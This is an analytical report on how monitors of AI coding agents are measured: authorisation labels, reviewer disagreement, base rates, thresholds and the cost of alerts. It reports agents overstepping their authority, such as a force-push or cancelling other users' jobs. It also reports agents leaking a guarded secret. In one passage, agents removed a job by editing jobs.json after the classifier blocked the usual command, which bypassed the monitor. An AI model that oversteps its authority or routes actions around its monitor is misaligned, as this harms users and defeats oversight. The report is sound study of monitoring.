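Most of the difficulty lies in judging what the user has "implicitly" authorized. For example, the instruction "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder" (*DelegationBench*, Pochampally 2026) plausibly covers moving an image to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, but not deleting it permanently. A benchmark can avoid the problem by stating in the prompt what the agent may do, but this changes the agent's behaviour as well as the labels. When Qu and colleagues removed such a statement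 from otherwise identical prompts, Claude Code's rate of overeager runs rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its monitor recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. In one case, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change awaiting review), and the monitor treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites history on the server.

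### Why approval is a weak standard

A user's approval may not settle whether a monitor raised a false alarm or missed something, because people approve of things they never asked for. Pochampally had three computer science students say what an agent should do in 156 short scenarios, including 12 pairs that differed only in whether the user had requested the action. In one pair, the agent proposes to move a meeting after the user has asked either for the move or only for a report on calendar conflicts. Across the 12 pairs, 80.6% of the students' votes were for going ahead when the user had requested the action. Without a request, the share fell to 52.8%, but a majority still favoured going ahead in 8 of the 12 cases. This is limited evidence, from three students judging actions that didn't affect them, but it is a reason not to treat approval as proof of authorisation.

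The approvals users actually give are worse evidence of whether an action is acceptable than approvals given after careful thought. Suppose an agent attempts ten harmful actions and a hurried user approves nine of them. If the user's answers are the labels, a monitor that blocks all ten gets one catch and nine false alarms, while a monitor that blocks only the action the user refused gets perfect recall and precision. This matters in practice because users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic, and an approval doesn't show whether the user read the command.

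A better version of the standard is what the user would have said after reading the command and understanding its effects. But working out that answer is about as hard as working out what the user had authorised.

Anthropic's test set of 52 real overeager actions comes from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it. The set therefore omits overeager actions that an employee approved and no later check flagged. If monitors tend to overlook the same actions as people do, the measured miss rate is too low.

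### How often reviewers disagree

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, measured how far reviewers agree on 125 actions by coding agents. Each reviewer labelled every action as safe, as needing approval or as one to block. Turan summarised their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the share of pairs of ratings that match, and Pₑ is the share that would match if reviewers chose labels at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Turan's reviewers had a kappa of 0.52, which is usually described as moderate agreement. If they had used the three labels equally often, chance agreement would be one third, and a kappa of 0.52 would mean about 68% of pairs matched.

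The reviewers disagreed mostly about how much risk to accept. The most pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the most cautious called 45 safe. A monitor that flagged exactly the 80 actions the cautious reviewer considered unsafe would have 100% precision by that reviewer's labels. The pragmatic reviewer considered only 38 actions unsafe, so by those labels the monitor's precision would be at most 48%.

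The reviewers in this study were language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded character, so some of the disagreement is built in, and real colleagues might agree more or less. The set is small and deliberately weighted towards hard cases. One person, Turan, wrote the reference labels, and the simulated reviewers' majority label matched them only 74% of the time. The study supports the claim that labels for difficult actions are contestable, but it can't show how much people would disagree about them.

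Studies with human annotators support the same conclusion. Pochampally's students reached 0.543 on a similar chance-corrected measure of agreement when they judged only whether the agent should act. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether agents had respected stated limits on their authority and safety, and agreed on 128 of 160 recorded runs. Agreement looks higher in *AURA-Eval* (2026), where all three annotators gave the same safety label to 70 of 84 actions. The annotators also found some scenarios ambiguous because they contained no clear user request, and the developers dropped these from the benchmark. Dropping them makes the labels less ambiguous in later use but leaves out some of the hardest cases.

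Even modest disagreement over labels can change an error rate substantially. In *SteerBench-Work*, Serdar and Mertayak (2026) asked models whether to proceed with or hold 106 proposed workplace actions. By the benchmark owners' labels, the models wrongly held 28.1% of authorised work (false alarms) and wrongly allowed 1.0% of unsafe work (misses). Three other raters then labelled the same actions, and their majority matched the owners on 87.7% of them, differing on about 13. Scoring the same model answers by the raters' majority labels raised the false alarm rate to 41.1% and lowered the miss rate to 0.36%.

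### A test on ambiguous requests

A fixed rule can make labels consistent. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one to test Claude Code's monitor on AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts. The prompts ask an agent to delete stored files or stale branches, cancel cluster jobs, or restart services. They vary in how explicit the request is, how many objects it might match and how much damage a mistake could do. In these sessions, the agent attempted 253 actions that would change something.

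Under the rule, a request authorises actions only on objects that match its ticket number, owner and environment. For example, if a user says "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" about the development queue, the agent may cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`, which has the same ticket number but presumably belongs to someone else. An agent that picks the closest name could easily confuse the two. A language model applied the rule to each action, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. Reversing the six labels they disagreed on would barely change the results.

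The monitor let through 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions, a miss rate of 81%. It blocked 22 of the 111 authorised ones, a false positive rate of 19.8%.

The rule is mechanical, but it still reflects someone's choice about what counts as authority. In one version of the job task, the user only remarks that the stale job "could use attention", and the rule counts this as authority to cancel it. Anthropic's instructions treat a remark like "can we fix this?" as a question, so a monitor that follows them could block the cancellation, and the block would be scored as a false alarm. Serdar and Mertayak similarly say that holding an action may be defensible when its authorisation is this ambiguous. Some of the misses are disputable too. When the user refers to "the stale jobs" without "my", the rule still authorises cancelling only the user's own, so letting the agent cancel anyone else's is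 scored as a miss.

### Actions the monitor never judged

Many of the 115 misses were actions that the classifier, the model Claude Code's monitor uses to judge actions, never evaluated. The monitor lets an agent edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier, on the reasoning that users can review such edits through version control. Of the 253 actions in AmPermBench, 93 were edits of this kind.

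| | Unauthorised actions let through | Authorised actions blocked |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Judged by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| Never shown to the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

In one traced example, the agent tried to cancel a job with the usual command, `scancel`, and the classifier blocked it. The classifier did not examine an edit to the project file `jobs.json` that removed the same job. The usual command was often unavailable, so agents edited the file instead, with no apparent intent to evade the monitor.

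A user can lose a job whether the classifier misjudged the action or never saw it, but the two kinds of miss need different fixes. Lowering the threshold may catch more of the 64 actions that the classifier judged and let through, but it can't catch the 51 that the classifier never saw. Even a classifier that blocked everything it saw would have had a recall of only 64% on this benchmark. Catching the rest requires sending more kinds of action to the classifier, which takes time and can cause new false alarms.

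The coverage gap also hides how poorly the classifier did on the actions it judged. It blocked about 30% of the unauthorised actions and 32% of the authorised ones, which is no better than blocking at random. The real false positive rate may be somewhat lower, because agents retried some blocked commands one target at a time and each retry counted as a further false alarm. The classifier's own misses are clearest in the branch tasks, where agents used only commands that it judges and it let through 17 of 22 unauthorised actions.

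The size of the gap depends on the work. AmPermBench put files that controlled jobs and stored data inside the project folder, where an edit can do what would normally take a command. In most software projects, an edit changes only code. Even so, rules decide a large share of ordinary actions before they reach a model. *SWE-BENIGN* (2026) collects 4,000 harmless actions from real Claude Code sessions. Only 2,110 would reach the classifier, because the rest are file reads and edits that pass automatically. If the classifier wrongly blocked 20 actions, the false positive rate would be 0.5% of all 4,000 actions or 0.9% of the 2,110 it classified.

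This partly explains why AmPermBench's 81% miss rate doesn't contradict the 17% that Anthropic reports. Anthropic measured its classifier alone, so the closer comparison is AmPermBench's 70.3%. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of actions. Anthropic collected cases in which an agent overstepped during its employees' ordinary work and was noticed. AmPermBench places authorised and unauthorised objects side by side, with names that differ by a letter or two, to make the boundary hard to find. Its result is a reason to distrust the monitor with vague requests about shared systems, but it doesn't show how often the monitor fails in everyday use. Ji and colleagues also tested only one model, with one run per prompt, in April 2026. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the state of the code repository.

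### Which standard to use

Authorisation is the best standard for deciding what a monitor should block, because it depends on information that exists before the action runs. Under this standard, an agent gets no credit for a lucky guess, and a monitor isn't penalised for blocking one. If the request is ambiguous, the label should record that, because forcing the case into "authorised" or "unauthorised" counts disagreement among reviewers as monitor error.

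Harm is the right standard for estimating how serious misses are and deciding which to fix first. It works best alongside a separate judgement of authorisation. In its review of flagged sessions, Anthropic graded harm and authorisation separately, with severity running from 0, for a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company. Separate grades distinguish damage the user ordered from damage the agent caused on its own initiative, which a monitor has much more reason to prevent.

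User approvals are useful for studying interruptions. If a user reads a prompt carefully and approves the action, the prompt has taken the user's time without changing what the agent does, much like an effective false positive from a static analyser. That is a good reason to ask less often about such actions, but approval is weak evidence that they were safe.

A quoted error rate therefore means little unless its source also gives the labelling rule and says which actions the monitor judged. Two developers could both report a 10% miss rate even though one counted only damaging actions that reached the classifier and the other counted every unauthorised action the agent took.

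## How rare harms and repeated checks multiply false alarms

Even when everyone agrees on the labels, most of a monitor's alarms can be false despite a low false positive rate, as the invented table of 10,000 actions showed. An agent also takes many actions in a session, and each one is another chance for a false alarm.

### Precision from recall, false positive rate and base rate

Suppose a monitor judges N actions and the base rate is b, so that bN of them are harmful. With recall r, the monitor catches rbN. The other (1 − b)N actions are harmless, and with a false positive rate of f they produce f(1 − b)N false alarms. When we calculate precision from these numbers, N cancels out:

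precision = rb ÷ (rb + f(1 − b))

The table below applies this to a million actions, using the 83% recall and 0.4% false positive rate that Anthropic published for its two-stage monitor.

| Base rate | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Precision |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because almost all actions are harmless in every row. Precision falls because there are fewer and fewer harmful actions to catch.

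Better recall raises precision only slightly. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, perfect recall would raise precision from 2.0% to 2.4%, while cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would raise it to 17%. Recall still matters because precision doesn't measure the harm caused by misses.

The same formula can be written as odds. The ratio of correct alarms to false ones is (r ÷ f) × (b ÷ (1 − b)). For this monitor, r ÷ f is about 208, so an alarm multiplies the odds that an action is harmful by about 208. That is strong evidence, but if the odds start at 1 to 9,999, an alarm raises them only to about 1 to 48.

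### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Security researchers met this problem long before AI agents, in intrusion detection systems, which search a computer network's logs for signs of a break-in. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) appears to be the first full statement of it. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while forgetting how rare the condition is. Axelsson's example is a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

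Axelsson then imagined a small network with a couple of dozen users, which produces a million log entries a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten entries. Treating every ten entries as one event gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions.

With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the system would raise about one false alarm a day alongside two correct ones, for a precision of 66%. Lowering recall to 70% would reduce precision only to 58%. But raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 would produce 100 false alarms a day and reduce precision to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to avoid false alarms limits such a system more than the ability to recognise intrusions.

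Axelsson also expected a security officer to start ignoring the alarms well before that point, even with enough time to investigate them all. This part of his argument is weaker because nobody had run experiments on intrusion alarms, so he relied on research about people who operate industrial plants.

Several of the detectors that researchers had tested by then had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high for Axelsson's imagined network, where between about 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would have been right. The best detectors came close to the rate he required, although he doubted that their results would hold on real networks. This was still more hopeful than the paper's earlier version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), in which he doubted that even detectors based on fixed rules could reach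 a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and still catch half of all intrusions.

A later paper, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, considers how to respond to doubtful alarms when few of a system's users are hackers. Acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" instead. Waiting makes sense if evidence about a user builds up over time, but it is much less useful when an agent is about to delete the only copy of something.

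### The same arithmetic for coding agents

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) calculated precision in *StepShield* for detectors that watch coding agents. Their main test collection has 7,935 runs. In 639 of them (8.1%), the agent goes "rogue", meaning it departs from its authorised task in a way that causes or risks harm. One detector is a language model that judges each step in context, and another searches for 847 text patterns associated with security problems. The last row of the table shows the precision calculated for the same detectors at a much lower base rate.

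| | Language model | Text patterns |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Recall | 95.4% | 86.1% |
| False positive rate | 5.6% | 77.8% |
| Precision if 8.1% of runs are rogue | 60% | 9% |
| Precision if 1 run in 10,000 is rogue | 0.17% | 0.01% |

Both detectors catch most rogue runs, but the pattern matcher's precision is 9%, barely better than the 8.1% expected from picking runs at random. The language model is far more precise, but if 1 in 10,000 runs were rogue, only about 1 in 590 of its alarms would be right.

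Felicia and colleagues call an 8.1% failure rate realistic and even conservative, since agents fail more often on other safety benchmarks. But those benchmarks are designed to provoke failures, so they are poor evidence of how often agents fail in ordinary work. The 60% precision is therefore probably close to a best case. It is also a projection, because the recall and false positive rates come from a separate test on 108 rogue runs and 108 clean ones, in which the language model wrongly flagged only six of the clean runs.

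### How repeated checks add up

The language model's false positive rate of 5.6% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.4% because the two rates have different alarm units. An alarm unit is what an operator counts alarms over, such as an action, a session or a whole task. Anthropic's 0.4% is the share of harmless actions that its monitor blocked. The 5.6%, from *StepShield*, is the share of clean runs in which the detector raised at least one alarm.

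Converting between them takes one formula. If a monitor wrongly flags a harmless action with probability p, it passes that action with probability 1 − p. If its mistakes are independent, it passes all n actions in a harmless session with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm in the session is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| False positive rate per action | 10 actions | 50 actions | 200 actions |
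| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.4% | 4% | 18% | 55% |

A monitor that wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions would raise at least one false alarm in more than half of harmless sessions with 200 judged actions. To keep that share down to 5%, it could wrongly flag only about 0.026% of harmless actions, or 1 in 3,900. In the SWE-BENIGN collection, about half of the actions would reach Claude Code's classifier, so a session with 200 judged actions might contain nearly 400 in total.

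The runs in *StepShield* average about 13 steps. If mistakes were independent, a false positive rate of 5.6% per run would correspond to about 0.45% per step, which is close to Anthropic's figure. The same detector would raise a false alarm on about 60% of 200-step runs. A monitor tested on short tasks and then used on long ones is therefore likely to interrupt many more sessions than the test suggested.

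### When alarms cluster

A monitor's mistakes are rarely independent. If it misreads an unusual deployment script, it will probably misread that script every time the agent runs it. An agent may also retry a blocked command in a slightly different form and get blocked again.

Clustering concentrates false alarms in fewer sessions without changing the average number per session. That average is np, where n is the number of actions and p is the false alarm rate per action, or 0.8 for 200 actions at 0.4%. According to Gao, if nothing is known about how the monitor's mistakes are related, the share of harmless sessions with a false alarm can be anywhere between p and np, up to a maximum of 100%. The share is p if every session with a false alarm has one on every action, and np if no session has more than one. For 200 actions at 0.4%, the range is 0.4% to 80%.

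The only published figure from real use comes from Gusto, a company whose engineers use Claude Code. According to Anthropic, about 10% of sessions there include a block. Mistaken blocks alone would produce that share if they occurred independently at a rate of 0.4% and each session had about 26 judged actions. Much longer sessions could produce the same share if the blocks were clustered. Anthropic takes the figure as evidence that the monitor is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but that conclusion requires a count of how many blocks were correct.

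Clustering of false alarms matters a lot for rules that respond to repeated alarms. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If each harmless action had an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, the chance that any given three in a row would all be blocked would be about 1 in 16 million, so the rule would almost never interrupt harmless work. But if an agent keeps retrying an action the monitor misunderstands, three false blocks in a row could be fairly common.

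An average false positive rate can also hide false alarms that are concentrated in one kind of task. When Gao tested a monitor that used only information visible outside the model, its false positive rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks that involved the messaging app Slack. Both rates are imprecise because they come from the same two false alarms. Still, a team that mostly does tasks prone to false alarms could find the monitor unusable while other teams are satisfied with it.

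### Setting the threshold per call or per episode

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) shows how much recall can depend on the alarm unit. In the experiment, one agent holds a secret, such as an access token, and is told never to share it. A second agent asks for it repeatedly, for up to 20 rounds. The first agent often refuses several times before giving in. Before each of the first agent's model calls, a probe estimates whether the output will contain the secret.

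Raghav first set the threshold per call, so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in control episodes, where nobody asked for the secret. He then chose a stricter one per episode, so that only about one in twenty episodes in which the agent never leaked would have any alarm. On the test episodes with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, the two thresholds gave these results:

| | Set per call | Set per episode |
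| :- | -: | -: |
| Leaking calls caught | 31 of 38 (82%) | 8 of 38 (21%) |
| Leaking episodes with an alarm by the first leak | 33 of 38 (87%) | 10 of 38 (26%) |
| Calls flagged in episodes without a leak | 77 of 1,407 (5.5%) | 2 of 1,407 (0.1%) |
| Episodes without a leak that had an alarm | 30 of 51 (59%) | 2 of 51 (4%) |
| Flagged calls that were leaks | 31 of 129 (24%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |

Episodes without a leak had a median of 23 scored calls. If each call had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 69% of these episodes would have had at least one. The actual share was 59% because the false alarms clustered somewhat, but that was still far too high to use the per-call threshold for stopping agents. Reducing the share to 4% made the probe miss most of the leaks it had previously caught.

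The drop in recall is large, but its size is uncertain. With only 38 leaks, the 95% interval around the 26% runs from 3% to 58%. Raghav also picked the stricter threshold using the test episodes, to illustrate the tradeoff. When he picked it using the training episodes instead, 29% of test episodes without a leak had an alarm.

Measuring recall by episode instead of by call can also make a weak monitor look good. Raghav compared the probe with Jev, a commercial model that reads the transcript, at a threshold where Jev flagged slightly fewer calls than the probe did in episodes without a leak. Jev caught only 10 of the 38 leaking calls. But 28 of the 38 leaking episodes (74%) had an alarm at or before the first leak, mostly because Jev had flagged an earlier call that leaked nothing. Jev also raised an alarm in 61% of the episodes without a leak, so its alarms give little information about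 whether the agent will leak.

### Matching the unit to what an alarm does

The right unit for measuring false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm sends one call to a reviewer and the agent can then carry on, the reviewers' work grows with the number of flagged calls, so the rate per call is the right measure. In that case, Raghav's lenient threshold may be a good choice because it catches most leaks while sending reviewers 5.5% of harmless calls.

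If an alarm halts the agent, the first false alarm ends the session, so the relevant measure is the share of harmless sessions with at least one alarm. With a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a false alarm would stop an agent after 250 harmless actions on average, compared with 20 at a rate of 5%.

Some monitors need both a false-alarm rate per action and a measure of how often they stop a session. When Claude Code's monitor blocks an action, the agent usually finds another approach, so a false alarm leads to one retry. Anthropic acknowledges that a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would be a serious problem on long tasks if every false alarm ended the session. Only the rule about repeated blocks can stop the agent, so the share of sessions that trigger it needs to be measured separately.

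The unit can be larger than a session. Gao counted ten attempts at the same task as one unit, to test a system that might retry a task several times. Any of the attempts could trigger a false alarm, so a monitor that rarely raises one on a single attempt may still interrupt a large share of tasks.

Raghav suggests using a lenient threshold to send calls to review and a strict one to halt the agent. He also tried requiring a second detector to agree before halting, but this didn't help. With at most one in twenty leak-free episodes halted, the best pair caught 9 of the 38 leaking episodes, while the probe alone caught 10. Both detectors used the same input, and the second missed most leaks at such strict settings. A reviewer with different information, such as the drafted reply, would probably help more.

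### What to do when the base rate is unknown

This arithmetic depends on how often agents do harm, which nobody knows. Axelsson admitted that his own base rates were subjective. But an operator can often make a decision without an exact figure.

An operator can work out how common harm would have to be for a monitor's alarms to be worth reading. Half of the alarms are right when the odds of harm equal the false positive rate divided by the recall. For a monitor with a recall of 83% and a false positive rate of 0.4%, about 1 action in 208 would have to be harmful. To keep false alarms within 10% of all alarms, Google's limit for code review, about 1 action in 24 would have to be harmful. An operator who is confident that harm is rarer than 1 action in 208 can expect most of this monitor's alarms to be false.

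The number of alarms also limits how high the base rate can be. A monitor can't catch more harmful actions than it raises alarms, so the number of harmful actions is at most the number of alarms divided by recall. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewing agent denied 7 of the 720 actions it judged, and its recall on synthetic overeager actions was 90.3%. If its recall on real harms is the same, at most about 8 of the 720 actions (1.1%) were harmful. If people checked the denials and found only two correct, the estimate would fall to 0.3%. These figures are rough because they rest on only seven alarms, and the bound would double if recall on real harms were half as high.

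Reviewing a random sample of actions is a way to check the base rate without relying on the monitor's recall. If 1 action in 1,000 were harmful, a reviewer who checked 3,000 random actions would have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful action, by the same formula as for repeated checks. Finding none is good evidence that the base rate is lower. Rarer harms require larger samples, and ruling out a base rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checks. The reviewer must also be able to recognise harm.

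Operators can also skip the base rate and start from an alert budget, the number of alerts they have time to handle. Suppose a monitor judges 50,000 agent actions a day and the team's reviewers can handle 40 alerts a day. A false positive rate of 0.4% would produce about 200 false alarms. If the monitor gives scores, the team can set the threshold without labels by sorting the scores from a typical day and placing it just below the 40th highest. If alarms halt the agent, the team should instead take the highest score from each session and set the threshold so that only an acceptable share of sessions exceed it. Gao describes the general aim as catching as much as possible while keeping false alarms within the budget.

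The team still has to test recall at that threshold on actions known to be harmful. If recall is too low, it needs a better monitor or more reviewers, because lowering the threshold would produce more alarms than the current reviewers can check.

A budget limits the amount of review work but doesn't ensure that the work is worthwhile. Axelsson's security officer could have kept to a budget of 100 alarms a day with 98% of them false. The reviewers' decisions give a direct measurement of precision, which is the share of alerts that turn out to be right.

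## What it costs to handle an alert

An alert budget of 40 a day is realistic only if reviewers can investigate that many. Their time is the easiest part of the burden to measure. Alerts also interrupt other work and can keep an agent waiting, and a false alert may make people slower to believe the next one.

### How long an investigation takes

Nobody seems to have published data on how long people take to review alerts about AI agents. The nearest figures come from static analysis and from security operations centres, teams that monitor an organisation's computers and networks for attacks.

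Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers and code reviewers at the Chinese technology company Tencent for *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*. They take about 10 minutes to check one warning from the company's static analyser. If the developer decides the warning is false, a second person checks it in case the bug is real. A false alarm therefore takes about 20 minutes to check, twice as long as a correct one.

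*A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern among security analysts. Five junior analysts at a commercial security operations centre thought aloud during 400 investigations, some of which involved attacks the researchers had planted. They took a median of eight steps to investigate alerts from successful attacks, twice as many as for other alerts. They could often dismiss a harmless alert after one decisive clue, such as a failed connection. The amount of work a false alarm creates thus depends on how much proof a team wants before dismissing it.

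Two industry surveys, both paid for by companies that sell AI security tools, imply very different times per alert. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* reports that a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average, with a median near 45. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes the other survey, in which the average organisation has seven people for 4,330 alerts a day and investigates 37% of them. That works out at about 229 investigated alerts per person per day, or two minutes each. The surveys almost certainly use different definitions of "investigate".

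*From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security operations, reports that there is no standard method for measuring the work an alert takes. Most industry figures instead give the time that elapsed before somebody responded or finished. The model assumes 10 minutes of work for a low-severity alert, with 2 for triage, 5 for analysis and 3 for writing it up. Those numbers come from practitioners' experience, not measurement, so 10 minutes is reasonable only as a working figure for a simple alert.

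Much of an investigation is finding out whether suspicious activity is normal for the organisation. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) interviewed 21 people who work in security operations centres. The number in the title is one analyst's estimate of how many alarms are false. Most false alarms were "benign triggers", where the rule correctly matched the activity it was written to detect, but the activity was legitimate. One customer sold fold-down tables, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database. Another team couldn't explain a flood of unusual network traffic until it learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone.

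A person who reviews an agent's actions faces the same kind of work. To judge a command that deletes a branch, the reviewer must find out what the user asked for and whether anybody still needs the branch. An alert that includes this information should take less time to review. Kersten and colleagues built a tool that shows relevant facts and ready-made searches next to each alert. Analysts who used it gathered more of the relevant information about real attacks in fewer steps, though the trial included only four analysts and 36 investigations.

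### Interruption, delay and lost trust

The time spent checking an alert doesn't include the effort of switching to it and back. Facebook's developers blamed this kind of switching for the failure of their nightly reports. Kersten and colleagues also saw analysts moving constantly between their main screen and outside tools, which takes time and disrupts concentration. None of these studies measured the interruption, so counting only the 10 minutes spent checking an alert probably underestimates the effort it takes.

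An agent that needs approval has to wait until someone answers, which can take much longer than the review itself. If it asks just after its user has left for lunch, it may wait an hour for an answer that takes ten seconds to give. The delay matters little when the agent has other work to do, or when the monitor blocks the action and the agent only has to try another way.

Software can respond to an alert much faster. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) tested a system that detects a possible intrusion, investigates it and recommends a response in a median of 6.3 seconds. Writing the explanation for the human analyst took 60% of that time. The 6.3 seconds end when the recommendation appears, and a person must then approve any irreversible step.

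Lost trust is the hardest cost to measure, because it reduces the value of future alerts. In 2013 attackers broke into the network of the US retailer Target and installed software to steal customers' card data. The company's new $1.6 million detection tool raised an alarm, and staff in Bangalore passed it to the security team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues, who retell the case, explain that most security operations centres avoid automatic responses because false alarms have made them distrust their tools. They speculate that the same distrust may explain why the Minneapolis team didn't act.

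### The lowest precision worth showing

OpenAI's report on its AI code reviewer combines these costs in one formula. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, rank precision above recall for usability, and want the reviewer to report findings that maximise this value:

P(correct) × saving − verification cost − P(incorrect) × false alarm cost

The saving is what a correct finding spares the programmer, such as hours of later debugging. The verification cost applies to every finding, correct or not. The false alarm cost is the further damage from an incorrect finding, such as an unnecessary code change or lost trust.

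The formula implies a minimum precision. Write p for the chance that a finding is correct, S for the saving, V for the verification cost and F for the false alarm cost. A finding is worth showing if

pS − V − (1 − p)F > 0

which rearranges to

p > (V + F) ÷ (S + F)

Suppose that checking a finding takes 10 minutes and a false alarm costs another 20.

| Saving from a correct finding | Lowest precision worth showing |
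| -: | -: |
| 300 minutes | 9% |
| 60 minutes | 38% |
| 30 minutes | 60% |
| 5 minutes | None is high enough |

In the last row, the finding saves less time than it takes to check, so the reviewer should stay silent even if it is certain of the finding. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook.

The lowest useful precision rises when programmers lose trust in the findings. If they come to dismiss half of all correct findings after checking them, a correct finding that would have saved 60 minutes saves only 30 on average, and the minimum rises from 38% to 60%. Some of these dismissals are unavoidable because people make mistakes even when they investigate.

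The minimum precision applies to the extra alerts that come from lowering the threshold, not to the average over all alerts. In the invented example of 10,000 actions, lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 caught 30 more harmful actions and added 178 false alarms, so about 14% of the extra alarms were right. That is worthwhile if each catch saves 300 minutes. Lowering the threshold again, from 50 to 30, caught 15 more and added 792 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of the extra alarms were right, far below the 9% minimum. The average precision at that threshold was still about 9%, so an operator who looked only at the average could easily miss the problem.

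The formula can also show how much time each real bug found must save to justify a known precision. Du and colleagues report that more than 90% of Tencent's static analysis warnings are false when they include cases left out of their test data. If a correct warning takes 10 minutes to check and a false one takes 20, checking warnings at 10% precision is worthwhile only if finding a real bug saves more than 190 minutes of later work. Some bugs in software with many users surely cause more work than that, so Tencent's preference for recall may be sensible despite the false warnings.

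When a program reads the alarms instead of a person, V and F can be close to zero, and so can the minimum precision. Trębacz and colleagues accept oversensitive checks while they train a model to write code, because no programmer has to read the results. They warn against using the same checker when programmers do have to read them.

The formula's weakness is its inputs. Nobody has measured F for any of these systems, and S depends on what would have happened without the alert. The percentages above are therefore useful for comparing situations but not as targets.

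### What OpenAI's code reviewer achieved

Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Under the assumptions above, a precision of 52.7% would justify showing comments that save at least 37 minutes each.

But acting on a comment doesn't prove it was right. A programmer may change harmless code because that is quicker than arguing, especially if an AI model makes the edit, or ignore a correct comment because the fault seems too small to fix. The figure measures how often comments influenced people. By Google's definition, the other 47.3% of comments were effective false positives. That is far above Google's 10% limit for code review, but the two companies' figures aren't comparable because Google calculates its rate from clicks.

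Programmers made changes after 53% of the reviewer's comments on code written by people and 46% of its comments on code written entirely by Codex. The lower rate may mean that the reviewer is less accurate on AI-written code, or that people take less care over code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues take the figures as a sign that the reviewer is similarly effective on both.

The reviewer also caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when the developers let the model look through the whole codebase and run programs than when it saw only the proposed change. This made reviews slower, and they may be too slow for an action monitor that must answer before a command runs.

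### Correct alerts cost time too

Even with perfect precision, people would still have work to do after each alert. Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic's models search open-source software for security flaws, is an example. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026, Infosecurity Magazine) describes a review of the project's public ledger. By 2 November 2026, the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

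The ledger seems to undercount fixes. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%, on its dashboard for the same date. Many of the reports were also recent, and a patch takes time to write, test and release. Still, a maintainer who receives a correct report has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and repair it without breaking anything else.

Outside security firms checked 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 94.2%. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says this share includes flaws somebody had already reported and flaws the maintainer is unlikely to fix. A report can therefore count as a true positive for Anthropic and still waste the maintainer's time.

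Duplicates also take up reviewers' time, since somebody has to recognise them. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the review behind the magazine's report, VulnCheck counted 2 duplicates in the ledger in September and 1,670 in November. The ledger marks a finding as a duplicate when it matches another of Anthropic's own, which suggests that VulnCheck is wrong to take the increase as a sign that other people had found and fixed the flaws first. An action monitor can also produce duplicates if an agent keeps retrying a blocked command, and grouping those alerts into one would save the reviewer from reading them all.

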